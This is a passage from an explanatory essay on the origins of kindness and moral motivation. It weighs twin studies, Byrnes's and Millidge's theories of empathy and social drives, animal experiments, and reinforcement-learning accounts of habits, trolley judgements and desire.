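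Those numbers are invented, but Byrnes reports in *Heritability* that real results are usually similar. For most adult traits in rich countries, about half the differences are associated with genes and almost none with the shared environment (*C*), though *C* is usually larger in childhood. Adoption studies also find that adoptive siblings grow up to be hardly more alike than strangers. Byrnes takes this as evidence that people keep learning. Parents affect how children behave at home, but the effect fades when the children leave and find out what suits them. He adds that even while children live at home, parents have less control than they might think. For example, a boy might enjoy a defiant thought 3,000 times a day, while his parents praise him only a few times and can't see what he is thinking.

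Some effects of upbringing do last. Hatemi and McDermott (2012) found that the shared environment strongly affects which political party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are. Eaves and colleagues (1990) found a strong effect on religious affiliation. Byrnes says that in these cases a child's surroundings set a default. Both parties are broad enough for most people to find a comfortable place in the one they grew up with, so they have little reason to leave. For kindness to last in the same way, a person would have to be able to stay kind without giving up much that she wanted, and this may be true for many people.

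The twin method can also miss an effect of upbringing. The equations hold only if each gene adds its effect separately, but some genes matter only in combination, and fraternal twins share only about a quarter of such pairs. Suppose that pairs of genes account for 40% of the differences in some trait and the shared environment for 10%. Identical twins then correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the formula gives *C* as 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, when the true value is 0.1. Adoption studies avoid this problem, which is why Byrnes relies on them more.

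Crime seems to be an exception to the general pattern, and it is closer to our subject than most of the traits in these studies. One of Byrnes's critics cited research on people who grew up in Sweden, in which the shared environment accounted for 26% of the differences in antisocial behaviour, including property, violent and drug offences. Byrnes fairly replied that the study followed people only into early adulthood, so it partly measured what they did while living with their parents. The critic doubted that crime in adolescence would leave no trace on later life. A conviction can make it harder to find honest work, so a bad home might have a lasting effect on a person's incentives even if the original habit fades. To separate lasting effects from those of living with parents, researchers would need to count only offences people committed long after leaving home.

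Differences in how parents treat their own children are harder to interpret. Waller and colleagues (2018) compared identical twins and found that the twin who received harsher and less affectionate parenting was more aggressive and callous. They thought the parenting was partly responsible. Byrnes thinks it is more likely that parents lose patience with the more difficult child. This is possible even though identical twins share their genes, because random events in brain development can give them different temperaments. Both explanations could be true, since a child who provokes harsh treatment may become more difficult as a result.

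### What twins cannot tell us about a culture

Twin studies can explain differences within a population but not its average level, so even a perfect one would miss the effect of anything a whole society has in common. Suppose that people return 80% of lost wallets in one country and 40% in another, purely because of what each culture teaches. A twin study in either country could still find no effect of the shared environment, because children raised in the same home are no more alike in their exposure to the national culture than children raised in different homes.

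Byrnes acknowledges this limit, and says that twin and adoption studies also reveal little about severe poverty, extreme abuse or new cultural trends. The gap between the Norwegian and Nigerian diplomats is therefore compatible with his account of upbringing. Which Norwegian family someone grows up in may hardly affect how they park in New York, even though growing up in Norway affects it a great deal.

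Twin studies also can't separate the influence of the culture people grew up in from that of the culture they live in now, because for most adults these are the same. A Norwegian in Oslo may be honest because of what she learned as a child or because of what her friends would think of her today. Migrants provide better evidence, especially those who no longer live among their compatriots. The ideal study would randomly give some children an unusually caring upbringing, or at least a regular companion from outside the family, and measure how they treated strangers decades later.

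### How long the habit lasts

Carried-over defaults do exist. Peysakhovich and Rand produced one in a single session, and the diplomats seem to have kept theirs for years. How long a default lasts probably depends less on how early someone learned it than on how often she uses it, whether she tries anything else and how quickly she would notice that the rules had changed. A shop assistant who handles money all day should lose purely habitual honesty sooner than a customer who gets the wrong change once a year.

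Byrnes is therefore too confident when he says that adults simply adapt. But Barnett's claim that moral principles outlast incentives is equally doubtful as a general rule, since people in the laboratory became less generous with experience, and diplomats from countries with little corruption may have committed slightly more parking violations each year. None of the evidence shows people staying kind out of habit after they have stopped wanting to be, which would refute Byrnes.

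Diplomats' parking would be a good place to test whether social pressure, an internalised rule or habit keeps people following a norm. If a Norwegian diplomat parks legally because his colleagues would disapprove otherwise, he should get more tickets when he is the only Norwegian at his mission, or when he drives alone at night in a distant part of the city. If he has internalised the rule, he should park legally in those situations too, and feel bad if he ever doesn't. If he is merely repeating what he did in Oslo, he should feel nothing the first time he parks illegally, and find it easier the next time.

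## Are there innate social drives, and how could they work?

If a Norwegian diplomat parks legally because his colleagues would otherwise disapprove, he must care what they think. Byrnes traces this kind of concern to innate social drives, but Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and theoretical neuroscience, has argued that we could come to care about other people without a drive specifically for that.

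### Empathy as a by-product of learning

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge starts from a problem facing any brain that learns by reward. The brain has only a few kinds of primary reward but encounters countless situations, most of them new, so it has to estimate how rewarding a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. For example, someone who likes chocolate will expect to like a chocolate biscuit she has never tried.

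Millidge thinks the same process can extend to other people. Suppose Maya has a single concept of eating chocolate that covers everyone who does it. This is efficient, because separate concepts for herself and for others would take at least twice as much memory and experience. It also means her brain represents "Ahmed is eating chocolate" in much the same way as "I am eating chocolate". If she has learned that eating chocolate herself is good, Ahmed eating it should seem somewhat good too. She would then be pleased for him, even though only her own chocolate had ever rewarded her.

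If Millidge is right, we would empathise most with those who resemble us, and empathy would be common among animals with brains like ours. He thinks both are true, and mentions experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food when doing so also shocked another rat. He thinks evolution and learning can also suppress empathy, so it doesn't make everyone kind. In one study he describes, Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents showed an early brain response to the suffering of both groups, but the response to the other side's suffering then weakened.

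Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with an example about tofu and feta. Both are pale foods that you can pick up with a fork, so a child who loves tofu might look forward to her first piece of feta. Once she has tasted it, though, whether she likes feta will depend on its taste and not on her liking for tofu. Maya can tell her own meals from Ahmed's at least as easily as she can tell tofu from feta, because she tastes the food and feels full only when she is the one eating.

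The update rule from earlier shows how quickly the spillover should disappear. Suppose Maya estimates the value of a situation by adding up the values of its features. Let *s* be the value of chocolate being eaten, *m* the value of the eater being her, and *o* the value of the eater being someone else. If her own chocolate is worth 1 and she has eaten plenty of it, *s* and *m* will each have risen to 0.5. The first time she sees Ahmed eat some, *o* is still 0, so she values this at *s* + *o* = 0.5.

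But Maya gets no reward when Ahmed eats, so she lowers both *s* and *o*. If she alternates between watching him eat and eating her own chocolate, with a learning rate of 0.25 for each feature, the value of his chocolate falls to about 0.05 after five rounds and 0.01 after ten, while the value of hers stays close to 1. She still has one concept of eating chocolate, but she has learned that its value depends on who is eating.

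Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He doesn't think this can explain why adults submit to torture or drastically change their lives for other people.

Millidge answered a similar objection by pointing out that people lose some empathy with experience, as when they get used to seeing suffering. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may detect the spillover and respond with a real reward or penalty, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This concedes much of what Byrnes argued for, because such a response is a social drive if it is innate. Millidge left open how much of it people learn.

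### Could a sociable life keep empathy going?

One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* agreed that spillover alone would not last, but thought a small extra circuit could stabilise it. The commenter added that even this circuit might be unnecessary in a sufficiently social environment. A small child can do very little for herself, so she usually does well when the people around her do.

In our example, suppose that happy people often share, so that Ahmed's good fortune brings Maya a reward of 0.3 on average. Her estimate will then settle at 0.3 instead of falling to zero. Her concern for Ahmed's happiness would last, but only while happy people went on sharing. Byrnes calls this self-interest and doubts that it works very well even as self-interest. Adolescents still depend on their parents, he says, yet are notorious for not caring how their parents feel. The commenter accepted that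 innate mechanisms, such as finding smiles rewarding, were probably needed as well.

Another commenter suggested that we predict other people by simulating them with our own brains, and so end up feeling what they feel. But a third described coming from behind to beat a stranger in an online strategy game, imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. If we can accurately picture someone's misery and enjoy it, something other than the simulation must determine how we react.

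Some spillover survives into adulthood. Byrnes says he still cringes a bit when he sees someone punched in the stomach, which fits his view that the brain learns little from each false alarm. But wincing is very different from wanting to help, and people who wince at a film of an operation often just look away.

### How can a fixed circuit respond to a learned idea?

Byrnes contrasts the steering part of the brain (the hypothalamus and brainstem), where genes specify the reactions, with a learning part (including the cortex and amygdala), whose contents are all learned during a person's life. Genes could make sweetness rewarding by connecting the tongue's taste receptors to the right place, but it is harder to see how they could make social situations rewarding.

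*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics which implies that you are stupid. The remark hurts, but to understand it you had to learn who Rita is, what her words mean and how people insult each other indirectly. Genes could not specify in advance which of your neurons would come to represent all this. If the pain comes from an innate circuit, we still have to explain how that circuit detects the insult. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

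Byrnes proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of an essay he first published in 2024. His account starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. Some respond to sights such as a scuttling spider, and he thinks others respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. Detectors of the second kind trigger what he calls the social attention reflex, which makes us turn our attention to that person.

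A detector of this kind responds only to what is present, yet people also become nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this by predictors, mostly in and around the amygdala, that learn which thoughts tend to accompany a reaction and can then trigger the reaction themselves. Maya's reflex can therefore occur when she merely thinks about her friend Zoe.

Another predictor learns to recognise Maya's own feelings. When she is distressed and notices how her body feels, it learns to associate her concept of distress with that state. It learns only while she is attending to her body. This restriction matters because people often think about feelings they are not having. If the predictor also learned while Maya sat calmly reading about a furious hero, it would start to associate the idea of fury with being calm.

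Now Zoe comes in, in tears, and catches Maya's eye. The reflex draws Maya's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Maya's concepts of feelings can then match Zoe, because she is thinking about Zoe. Maya knows from her own experience that tears go with distress, so seeing them activates her concept of distress, and the predictor responds as if she were distressed herself. But the signal passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex, so the steering part can treat it as information about somebody else.

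This is the same spillover that Byrnes said would soon disappear. It persists here because the predictor doesn't learn while Maya is attending to Zoe. In the chocolate example, the learning rate would be zero whenever she watched Ahmed, so repeated disappointments could never reduce the 0.5.

The signal isn't yet a reward. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a further circuit turns it into one, and this circuit depends on two other things. One is whether we regard the person as a friend or an enemy. The other is how important the encounter feels, as shown by a brief rise in bodily arousal. Leaving out some complications, we can write

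R = a × f × p

where *p* is how happy the other person seems (negative if they seem distressed), *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *a* is the arousal. If Zoe is distressed (*p* = −1), and she is a good friend (*f* = 0.8) whom Maya finds moderately important (*a* = 0.5), then *R* is −0.4, and Maya feels bad. If Zoe were an enemy (*f* = −0.8), *R* would be 0.4, and Maya would enjoy her distress. The same mechanism would therefore produce both compassion and spite.

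### How much of this is known?

Byrnes says in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that he is very confident about the detectors and the learned triggers, and fairly confident about the roles of attention and the gate. He regards his accounts of particular drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

It is well established that animals have innate reactions that depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that they can learn new triggers for them. A shift of attention could stop the right predictor from learning at the right moment. This is consistent with what neuroscientists know about attention, but nobody has shown that it happens when we look at another person. The cells that are supposed to register friends and enemies are also conjectural. Byrnes suspects that they are among the many small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied yet.

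He also assumes that the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, though he acknowledges in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that one could reject this assumption instead. If genes gave us even a rough concept of another person's distress, evolution would have had an easier problem to solve, and we would have less reason to believe such an elaborate solution.

One reader doubted that thinking "she's happy" resembles being happy closely enough for the predictor to confuse them. Byrnes replied with the analogy that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts but share a concept, which is how we can learn about juggling from watching other people. The reader also asked why we don't convince ourselves that all our friends are happy, if the thought is so rewarding. Byrnes answered that we can't usually believe things at will, although people try and sometimes succeed.

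### Sympathy, approval and their victims

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about us at the time.

| How I see the other person | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone I admire | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
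| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

*Sympathy Reward* makes us feel good when our friends seem happy and bad when they seem to be suffering. If Zoe loses her job, Maya feels bad for her, brings her dinner and is relieved when Zoe cheers up.

However, Maya could get some of the same relief by not thinking about Zoe. She might stop answering her messages, tell herself that Zoe is coping well, or decide that Zoe brought it on herself and doesn't deserve sympathy. Byrnes thinks people sometimes dehumanise others for this reason. The sight of a beggar bothers a passer-by only if she sees him as a person, so she has a motive to stop seeing him as one. A passer-by who felt no sympathy would have no such motive, though she wouldn't help him either.

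Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety makes it hard to look away, that love plays a part, and that we like to think of ourselves as compassionate because other people admire compassion.

That last motive comes from *Approval Reward*, which makes it pleasant when people we like or admire feel good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. Byrnes doesn't think this needs a separate circuit. We react most strongly to other people's feelings when they look us in the eye or speak to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. So when Zoe thanks Maya for dinner, Maya learns to want Zoe to be pleased with her as well as happy.

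Maya may help a colleague she admires to move house because she will enjoy his gratitude. But if he likes jokes about the office trainee, the same drive gives her a reason to make one, and she may find his laughter as rewarding as his thanks. Sympathy for the trainee might stop her, but it will be weak if she thinks the trainee is unimportant.

### Taking pride in whatever the group admires

Since thoughts can trigger the social attention reflex, Maya can get a little approval without an audience by imagining how a friend would react if he could see her. Byrnes suspects that most people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and that this is what we call pride. He has not measured it, and doing so would be hard because people don't notice it.

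If he is right, this would help explain why the woman who moved to the city still returns extra change. Nobody she knows will ever find out, but when she thinks of keeping the money, she also thinks faintly of how it would look to someone she respects. She follows the rule when nobody is watching, as we would expect if she had internalised it, and she still gets a reward for doing so.

Maya would take pride in whatever the people she admires value, whether that is honesty or baggy jeans. Byrnes says in the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default* that a norm could be almost anything, and that people whose friends admired genocide would probably admire it too. He thinks our other drives gently push norms towards things like eating well, avoiding pain and keeping friends. Norms can still go against those drives, as religious fasting and painful initiation rites show.

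A child could therefore absorb either kindness or cruelty from her culture and value it for its own sake. Culture would supply the norm without altering the drive, so its role would be more limited than the reader who challenged Byrnes suggested.

Another reader pointed out that a wish for approval explains why Maya would be honest among people who admire honesty, but not why she would punish a liar. Punishing him would win her approval only if people already took it as a sign that she valued honesty. Byrnes suggested that the pattern begins with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other insists on sushi, the first may get angry because she stands to lose her pizza. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike. Maya can then show that she dislikes lying by getting angry at a liar. This is plausible, but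 Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how a conflict turns a friend into an enemy.

### Rats that open doors

Byrnes built his theory partly to fit everyday experience, so that fit is not surprising. Research that other people did for other reasons is a better test.

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in a small tube with a door that another rat could open from outside. Most of the free rats learned to open it and release their companion, but did not bother with empty tubes. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both and usually shared the chocolate.

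The free rats may have opened the door because they wanted company. They kept opening it even when their companion came out into a separate compartment, which counts against this explanation. But Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that a desire for contact could still explain the results. An animal that first learns to open a door for company might keep opening it for some time after this no longer brings company.

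Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats helped strangers of a familiar strain but not those of an unfamiliar one. They then raised some rats from birth with another strain. As adults, these rats freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own strain.

A simple version of Millidge's view, in which empathy depends on physical resemblance, does not easily explain why the fostered rats helped animals that looked less like themselves. He could reply that the relevant resemblance is in how the brain represents others, which depends on experience. The result fits Byrnes's view more easily. He thinks we come to see others as friends partly because good things happen when they are around, so a rat should learn to treat its foster family's strain as friends. A drive to help friends could then be innate even though upbringing determines who counts as a friend.

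But the experiment doesn't show that rats detect one another's feelings in the way Byrnes proposes, and he doesn't claim that it does. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he points out that rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and that other rats might find the squeak rewarding. A rat could then help without representing its companion's happiness. Byrnes also looked for evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, as we would expect if a circuit produced both compassion and spite, but he found none either way.

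### Mouse circuits for company and care

Recent work on mice supports the idea that the hypothalamus contains social drives. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025) found one group of neurons there that is active when a mouse is isolated and another that responds when the mouse is reunited with others. The need for company seems to work rather like hunger, and touch does much to satisfy it.

Two teams reported in 2025 that mice also look after unconscious companions, licking and grooming them and pulling at their tongues. Wenjian Sun and colleagues linked this behaviour to neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and parental care. Fangmiao Sun and colleagues linked it to part of the amygdala.

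These studies support the idea that animals have dedicated circuits for social behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of concern for others. A lonely mouse wants company for itself, and a mouse that licks an unconscious companion could be responding to its smell or its stillness. The results fit the first step of Byrnes's theory, the innate detectors, but they don't test the step in which one animal uses its own concepts of feelings to detect another animal's feelings.

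### People who care less

Patricia Lockwood and colleagues (2024) studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps us judge what is worth doing. Participants could rest or make a physical effort to earn money for themselves or for someone else. Those with damage to this region were less willing than healthy people, or people with damage elsewhere in the brain, to work for the other person, and they used less force when they did. However, damage to one part of the region seemed to make people more helpful.

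This is stronger evidence than a brain scan because it shows that the region contributes to helping, not just that it is active at the same time. But it doesn't show that there is an innate drive. In Byrnes's scheme, the region belongs to the learning part of the brain, where people weigh up what they have learned to value. Damage there could stop someone from acting on concern for others, whether that concern was innate or learned.

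Psychopathy might seem a better test, since it looks like a missing social drive. Byrnes thinks the kind of psychopath seen in films has unusually low bodily arousal. In the formula above, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.05 would reduce Maya's distress at Zoe's tears from 0.4 to 0.04. Hunger doesn't pass through this circuit, so such a person would still want food as much as anyone, but would care little if others went without.

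Millidge thinks the problem is more general. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he notes that psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions, take excessive risks and learn poorly from punishment. He concludes that they are bad at learning what is rewarding, and that their lack of empathy is one result. His account predicts these wider problems, but they don't settle the question, because low arousal might cause some of them too. A person who is hardly alarmed by danger has less reason to avoid it.

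Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of one person's hand caressing, rejecting or hurting another's. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's did, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. This suggests that they can simulate other people's feelings but don't do so spontaneously, which fits a weak social attention reflex. It fits less well with the idea that they can't extend their own feelings to others, though a brain response to someone's pain doesn't show that they care about it.

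Even if psychopaths lack a drive that other people have, they may not have been born without it. The commenter who defended the sociable environment argued that many psychopaths learned to be antisocial in abusive homes, where kindness brought no benefit. A child in such a home could start with the usual drives and learn to ignore them.

Both Byrnes and Millidge assume that we use our own feelings to detect other people's. We can check this by studying people born unable to feel pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) found that these people could recognise pain in faces about as well as anyone else, but underestimated it when they watched injuries in which the victim's face and voice gave no sign of pain. We would expect this if a person needs to have felt pain to respond fully to the sight of an injury. Their success with faces suggests that people can also recognise pain in another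 way, perhaps by drawing on other kinds of distress they have felt themselves.

### What would show that a drive is innate?

If a social drive is innate, a child should find other people's happiness or approval rewarding even if it has never led to anything else she likes.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives several reasons to think the wish for admiration is innate. Children crave it from a very young age, often when nothing else depends on it. People seem to want it in every culture, though some people want it much more than others. Adults want it even from people who can do nothing for them. Byrnes says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more to help him.

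Early learning could explain all of this. If babies learn to value approval because it comes with food and cuddles, as Leo might have, nearly all of them would learn this, some more thoroughly than others. And a man who has learned that famous people's approval is usually worth having may want it from Tom Hanks without considering what he would gain from it. Age and universality therefore can't distinguish an innate drive from something that almost every baby learns.

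A better test would remove the opportunity to learn. Researchers could raise young rats so that another rat's relief was never followed by food, warmth or contact. If these rats worked to relieve a companion the first time they could, and kept doing so for months without any other reward, learning from other rewards would be a poor explanation. If they showed no interest, early learning would look more likely. The researchers would have to let the rats see and hear others throughout, because complete isolation might damage their social behaviour in other ways.

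Researchers could also look for the circuit itself. Byrnes suggests starting with the brain's innate face detector, tracing its connections into the hypothalamus and studying each target. If researchers found cells there that responded to a companion's distress, they could switch them off in rats that had already learned to free their companions. If the cells supply the reward for helping, the rats should gradually stop opening the door but still work for chocolate. Switching the cells off should make no difference if the rats help only because helping has brought them food or company.

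That experiment would show where the reward comes from, but the cells might respond to distress only because of something the rats learned early in life. To rule this out, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with rats that had no chance to learn that a companion's relief leads to anything good. If those rats also helped, and stopped when the cells were switched off, it would be hard to deny that they had an innate social drive. Even with such a drive, they might help only the strain they grew up with.

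## What can reinforcement learning not explain about moral motivation?

A rat may open a door that frees its companion because it pictures the companion getting out and likes that outcome. Or it may open the door because opening doors has turned out well before, without picturing anything. Reward can produce both kinds of behaviour, and psychologists have used the difference between them to explain why people are so reluctant to hurt one another.

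### Habits and plans

Cushman (2013) describes two ways of learning from reward. A *model-based* learner uses a map of what leads to what to work out the likely outcomes of each act, then picks the act with the best outcomes. A *model-free* learner has no such map, but keeps a learned value for each act in each kind of situation and picks the act with the highest value, so it can find an act attractive without knowing why. It also treats reaching a promising situation as rewarding in itself, so value spreads backwards from a payoff to the steps that led there.

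Experimenters can tell the two apart by making the outcome worthless. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed it until it loses interest in food, and return it to the lever. A rat that was planning would ignore the lever. Rats do ignore it in some conditions, but in others they keep pressing.

A rat trained to press a lever for food can keep pressing it when it is full and no longer wants the food. If human kindness worked the same way, and people kept helping others after they stopped wanting what helping brings about, Byrnes's account of kindness would be wrong.

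### Why pushing seems worse than flipping a switch

Some of our aversion to harm seems not to depend on outcomes. Cushman describes an experiment in which people performed pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic doll against a table. They knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. The reaction was weaker when they watched someone else do the same thing. If imagining an injury had upset them, watching should have upset them as much.

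Cushman uses model-free values to explain people's judgements about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. Most people approve of flipping a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, but few approve of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. A planner who only counted lives would treat the two cases alike. Cushman's explanation is that pushing people has led to distress and punishment since childhood, so the action itself has acquired a negative value, while flipping switches hasn't. Cushman also predicts that pushing someone with your hands should seem worse than pushing him equally hard with your buttocks, because using your hands is a more typical way to hurt people.

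Few of us have ever shot anyone, so most people's aversion to shooting someone can't come from having been punished for it. Cushman replies that people also learn these values by watching and listening to others. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, suggests that the planning system can train the habitual one by running through imaginary cases. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that a person can come to dislike an act that has never brought her reward or punishment.

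Crockett adds a third, *Pavlovian* system, which makes us approach good things and hold back from bad ones. These reactions are fixed, although we can learn what to expect. In her account, each system "votes" for an act and the votes add up. The Pavlovian reaction resembles an inborn default, the model-free value resembles a carried-over default, and the planner's vote is closer to a choice. All three could contribute to a single refusal to push.

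The Pavlovian system may also interfere with planning by making us abandon a line of thought when it reaches something terrible. Suppose each life saved counts as 1 and each death as −1. Diverting the trolley is then worth 5 − 1 = 4. If a person can't bear to think about the man on the side track, she ignores his death and values the act at 5. Now suppose she could instead open a trapdoor and drop a man in front of the trolley. This is also worth 4, but his death is what saves the others. If she stops thinking when she reaches it, she never gets to the five survivors, and the act seems to achieve nothing. Crockett thinks this may be why people object more to harming someone as a means than as a side effect. Cushman instead attributes these judgements to learning. He thinks that adopting the goal of harming a person has usually turned out badly, so we learn to dislike adopting it.

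Reinforcement learning theories treat moral decisions much like other decisions. Cushman finds this unsettling in *From moral concern to moral constraint*, because morality often feels like an absolute limit on what we may do. Model-free values may explain that feeling. In the trolley problem, a planner's objection to killing one person carries less relative weight as the number of people saved grows, but a habitual reluctance to push someone doesn't depend on that number.

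### Learning not to hurt a stranger

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) used electric shocks to study how people learn to avoid doing real harm, which judgements about imaginary trolleys don't show. In each round, participants chose between two pictures. One led to a blue zone about 70% of the time and to a yellow zone otherwise, and the other did the reverse. A second choice, inside the zone, determined whether there was a shock. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others.

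Suppose you choose the picture that usually leads to blue, but by bad luck you land in yellow and the stranger gets a shock. A planner would conclude that yellow is dangerous and choose the same picture again, since it usually leads to blue. A model-free learner would switch pictures because the last choice ended in a shock.

The 36 people in the final analysis used a mixture of the two strategies. On a scale from 0 (all habit) to 1 (all planning), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. This modest difference could change a decision. Suppose a picture's value is 0.6 under planning and 0.2 under habit. The combined value is then 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.42 for oneself, and 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.38 for the stranger. If the other picture is worth 0.4 in both cases, people would lean towards the first picture for themselves and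 the second for the stranger.

Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people avoid harming others automatically, as a default. Another possible explanation is that people put less thought into a stranger's shocks than into their own. Two findings count against this explanation, though the researchers accept that they don't rule it out. People took equally long over both kinds of decision, and they treated the stranger differently only after a shock, when they were more likely to switch choices.

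A newer study makes laziness look more likely, at least when people are earning something for others. Planning did not reduce the number of shocks in the shock experiment, but it did earn more in the game Huang, Du and Zhen (2026) used in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*. Their 92 participants planned less and formed habits more slowly when playing for an anonymous stranger than when playing for themselves. They earned about 624 points for the stranger and 662 for themselves. The difference in planning was smaller among people who generally gave more weight to others' interests. Perhaps people react quickly when they have hurt someone but don't try as hard to benefit a stranger.

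The shock experiment also complicates Cushman's theory. As he would expect, people who most strongly rejected harming one person to help several relied more on model-free learning when choosing for the stranger. But he ties model-free values to how bad an act feels, regardless of its results. In this study, several signs of model-free learning correlated with sensitivity to how much the victim suffers, and none clearly correlated with sensitivity to how unpleasant the act is to perform. These correlations were exploratory and came from a small group, so they are only a reason for caution about the theory.

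### Helping when better chances are rare

If helping were a simple habit, it should depend little on how good the other opportunities are. Vogel, Priestley and colleagues tested this in three studies with 510 people, reported in *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*. Participants watched a nature documentary and could occasionally interrupt it to make a physical effort for a chance at a reward. In some blocks the reward was for them, and in others it was for an anonymous person who would never know who had earned it. "Poor" blocks contained mostly small, unlikely rewards, and "rich" blocks mostly large, likely ones.

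In the first study, people accepted about 46% of the opportunities to help. They were more likely to accept the same offer in a poor block than in a rich one, and the difference was larger when the reward was for someone else. Animals similarly pass over small prey when larger prey is common. In a simple model, people help when the expected reward is greater than the value of what they would miss by helping. If a reward for a stranger is worth 5, and what they would miss is worth 4 in a poor block and 6 in a rich one, they will help only in the poor block.

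Helping that varies with the alternatives looks like a choice in the thin sense. A person could keep a rough running average of recent offers without noticing, and participants in the first study in fact believed that they were more likely to respond in rich blocks, the opposite of what they did. (The study says little about whether poor people are kinder than rich people, since it varied the offers and not anyone's income.)

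These experiments all show how people act on a concern for others that they already have. A reward account can explain the concern itself only if it explains what it is to want something for its own sake.

### Desire as whatever teaches the brain

Schroeder holds that to desire something intrinsically is for your brain to treat it as a reward, in the sense that getting it sets off reward learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, who is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step, then he wanted her to smile, or wanted something the smile indicates, such as her approval.

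This theory doesn't imply that kindness is secretly selfish. If a friend's recovery from an illness sets off the learning signal in Maya's brain, then she wants the recovery itself. The signal is part of wanting it, and she doesn't help in order to get the signal.

A review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that Schroeder conflates two meanings of "reward". In everyday speech, a reward is something you deserve or have worked for, and it changes your behaviour because you expect another one. A learning signal need not involve any of this. So even if scientists identify the learning signal, they may not have explained what desire is. Schroeder's theory can survive the objection if the same brain system explains why people act, feel and learn as they do when they want something.

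Pober accepts most of Schroeder's theory but thinks it identifies desire with the wrong part of the reward system. The brain tracks both the reward it expects and the reward it receives, and Pober identifies desire with the expectation. His example is Marge, who finds the idea of eating frogs' legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Schroeder's version, she seems to have wanted them all along, because her brain was already disposed to treat them as a reward, whereas on Pober's she began to want them once she expected to enjoy them. We can ask the same question about kindness when a boy dreads visiting his lonely grandmother but is always glad to see her cheer up. Pober's version fits better with Byrnes's view that people judge a plan by its learned value.

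Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory*, published online in 2022, holds that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, in the circumstances in which they occurred. This produces many "shards" of desire, each of which influences decisions in situations like those that formed it. A man might have one shard that makes him generous to friends and another that makes him ruthless in business. Both were formed by reward, but neither has reward as its goal. The theory can explain why he behaves differently in the two settings, but it could explain the reverse pattern just as easily, so it needs evidence about what he was rewarded for in each.

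### Prizes that make toddlers help less

Rewarding children for helping can make them help less, even though reward should make an act more likely. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2008 that twenty-month-olds who had received a toy for helping were less likely to help afterwards than those who had received nothing. Praise did not have this effect.

The simple update rule can't explain this. Suppose a toddler finds helping worth 0.4 because she likes to see people pleased, and a toy adds 0.6. The value of helping will rise towards 1. If the toys then stop, the value will fall back towards 0.4, but never below it. Under this rule, she should still help at least as much as a child who never got a toy.

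A reward theorist can reply that the toy changed what the child was learning about. She may have come to see helping as work done in exchange for a toy, which is different from helping someone who has dropped a peg, and which she has no reason to do without the toy. Or the toy may have drawn her attention away from the adult's relief, making that relief less rewarding. The second reply would explain why praise is harmless, since she already liked to see the adult pleased.

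The two replies lead to different predictions. If toddlers learn to expect a reward for helping, the first surprise toy they get after they have finished helping should do little to reduce their later helping. If toys distract them from the person, even that first toy should reduce later helping somewhat, because they would still look at the toy instead of the adult. Either way, defending the reward account requires saying more about how the child understands her situation.

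### Praise as a message

Parents don't hand out praise and blame the way a machine dispenses food pellets. Suppose Leo's father frowns when Leo snatches his sister's ball, a reward of −1, and praises him warmly for giving it back, a reward of 2. Each round of snatching and returning gives Leo a total reward of 1, while leaving the ball alone gives him 0. If he treats his father's reactions as plain reward, he will keep snatching the ball and giving it back.

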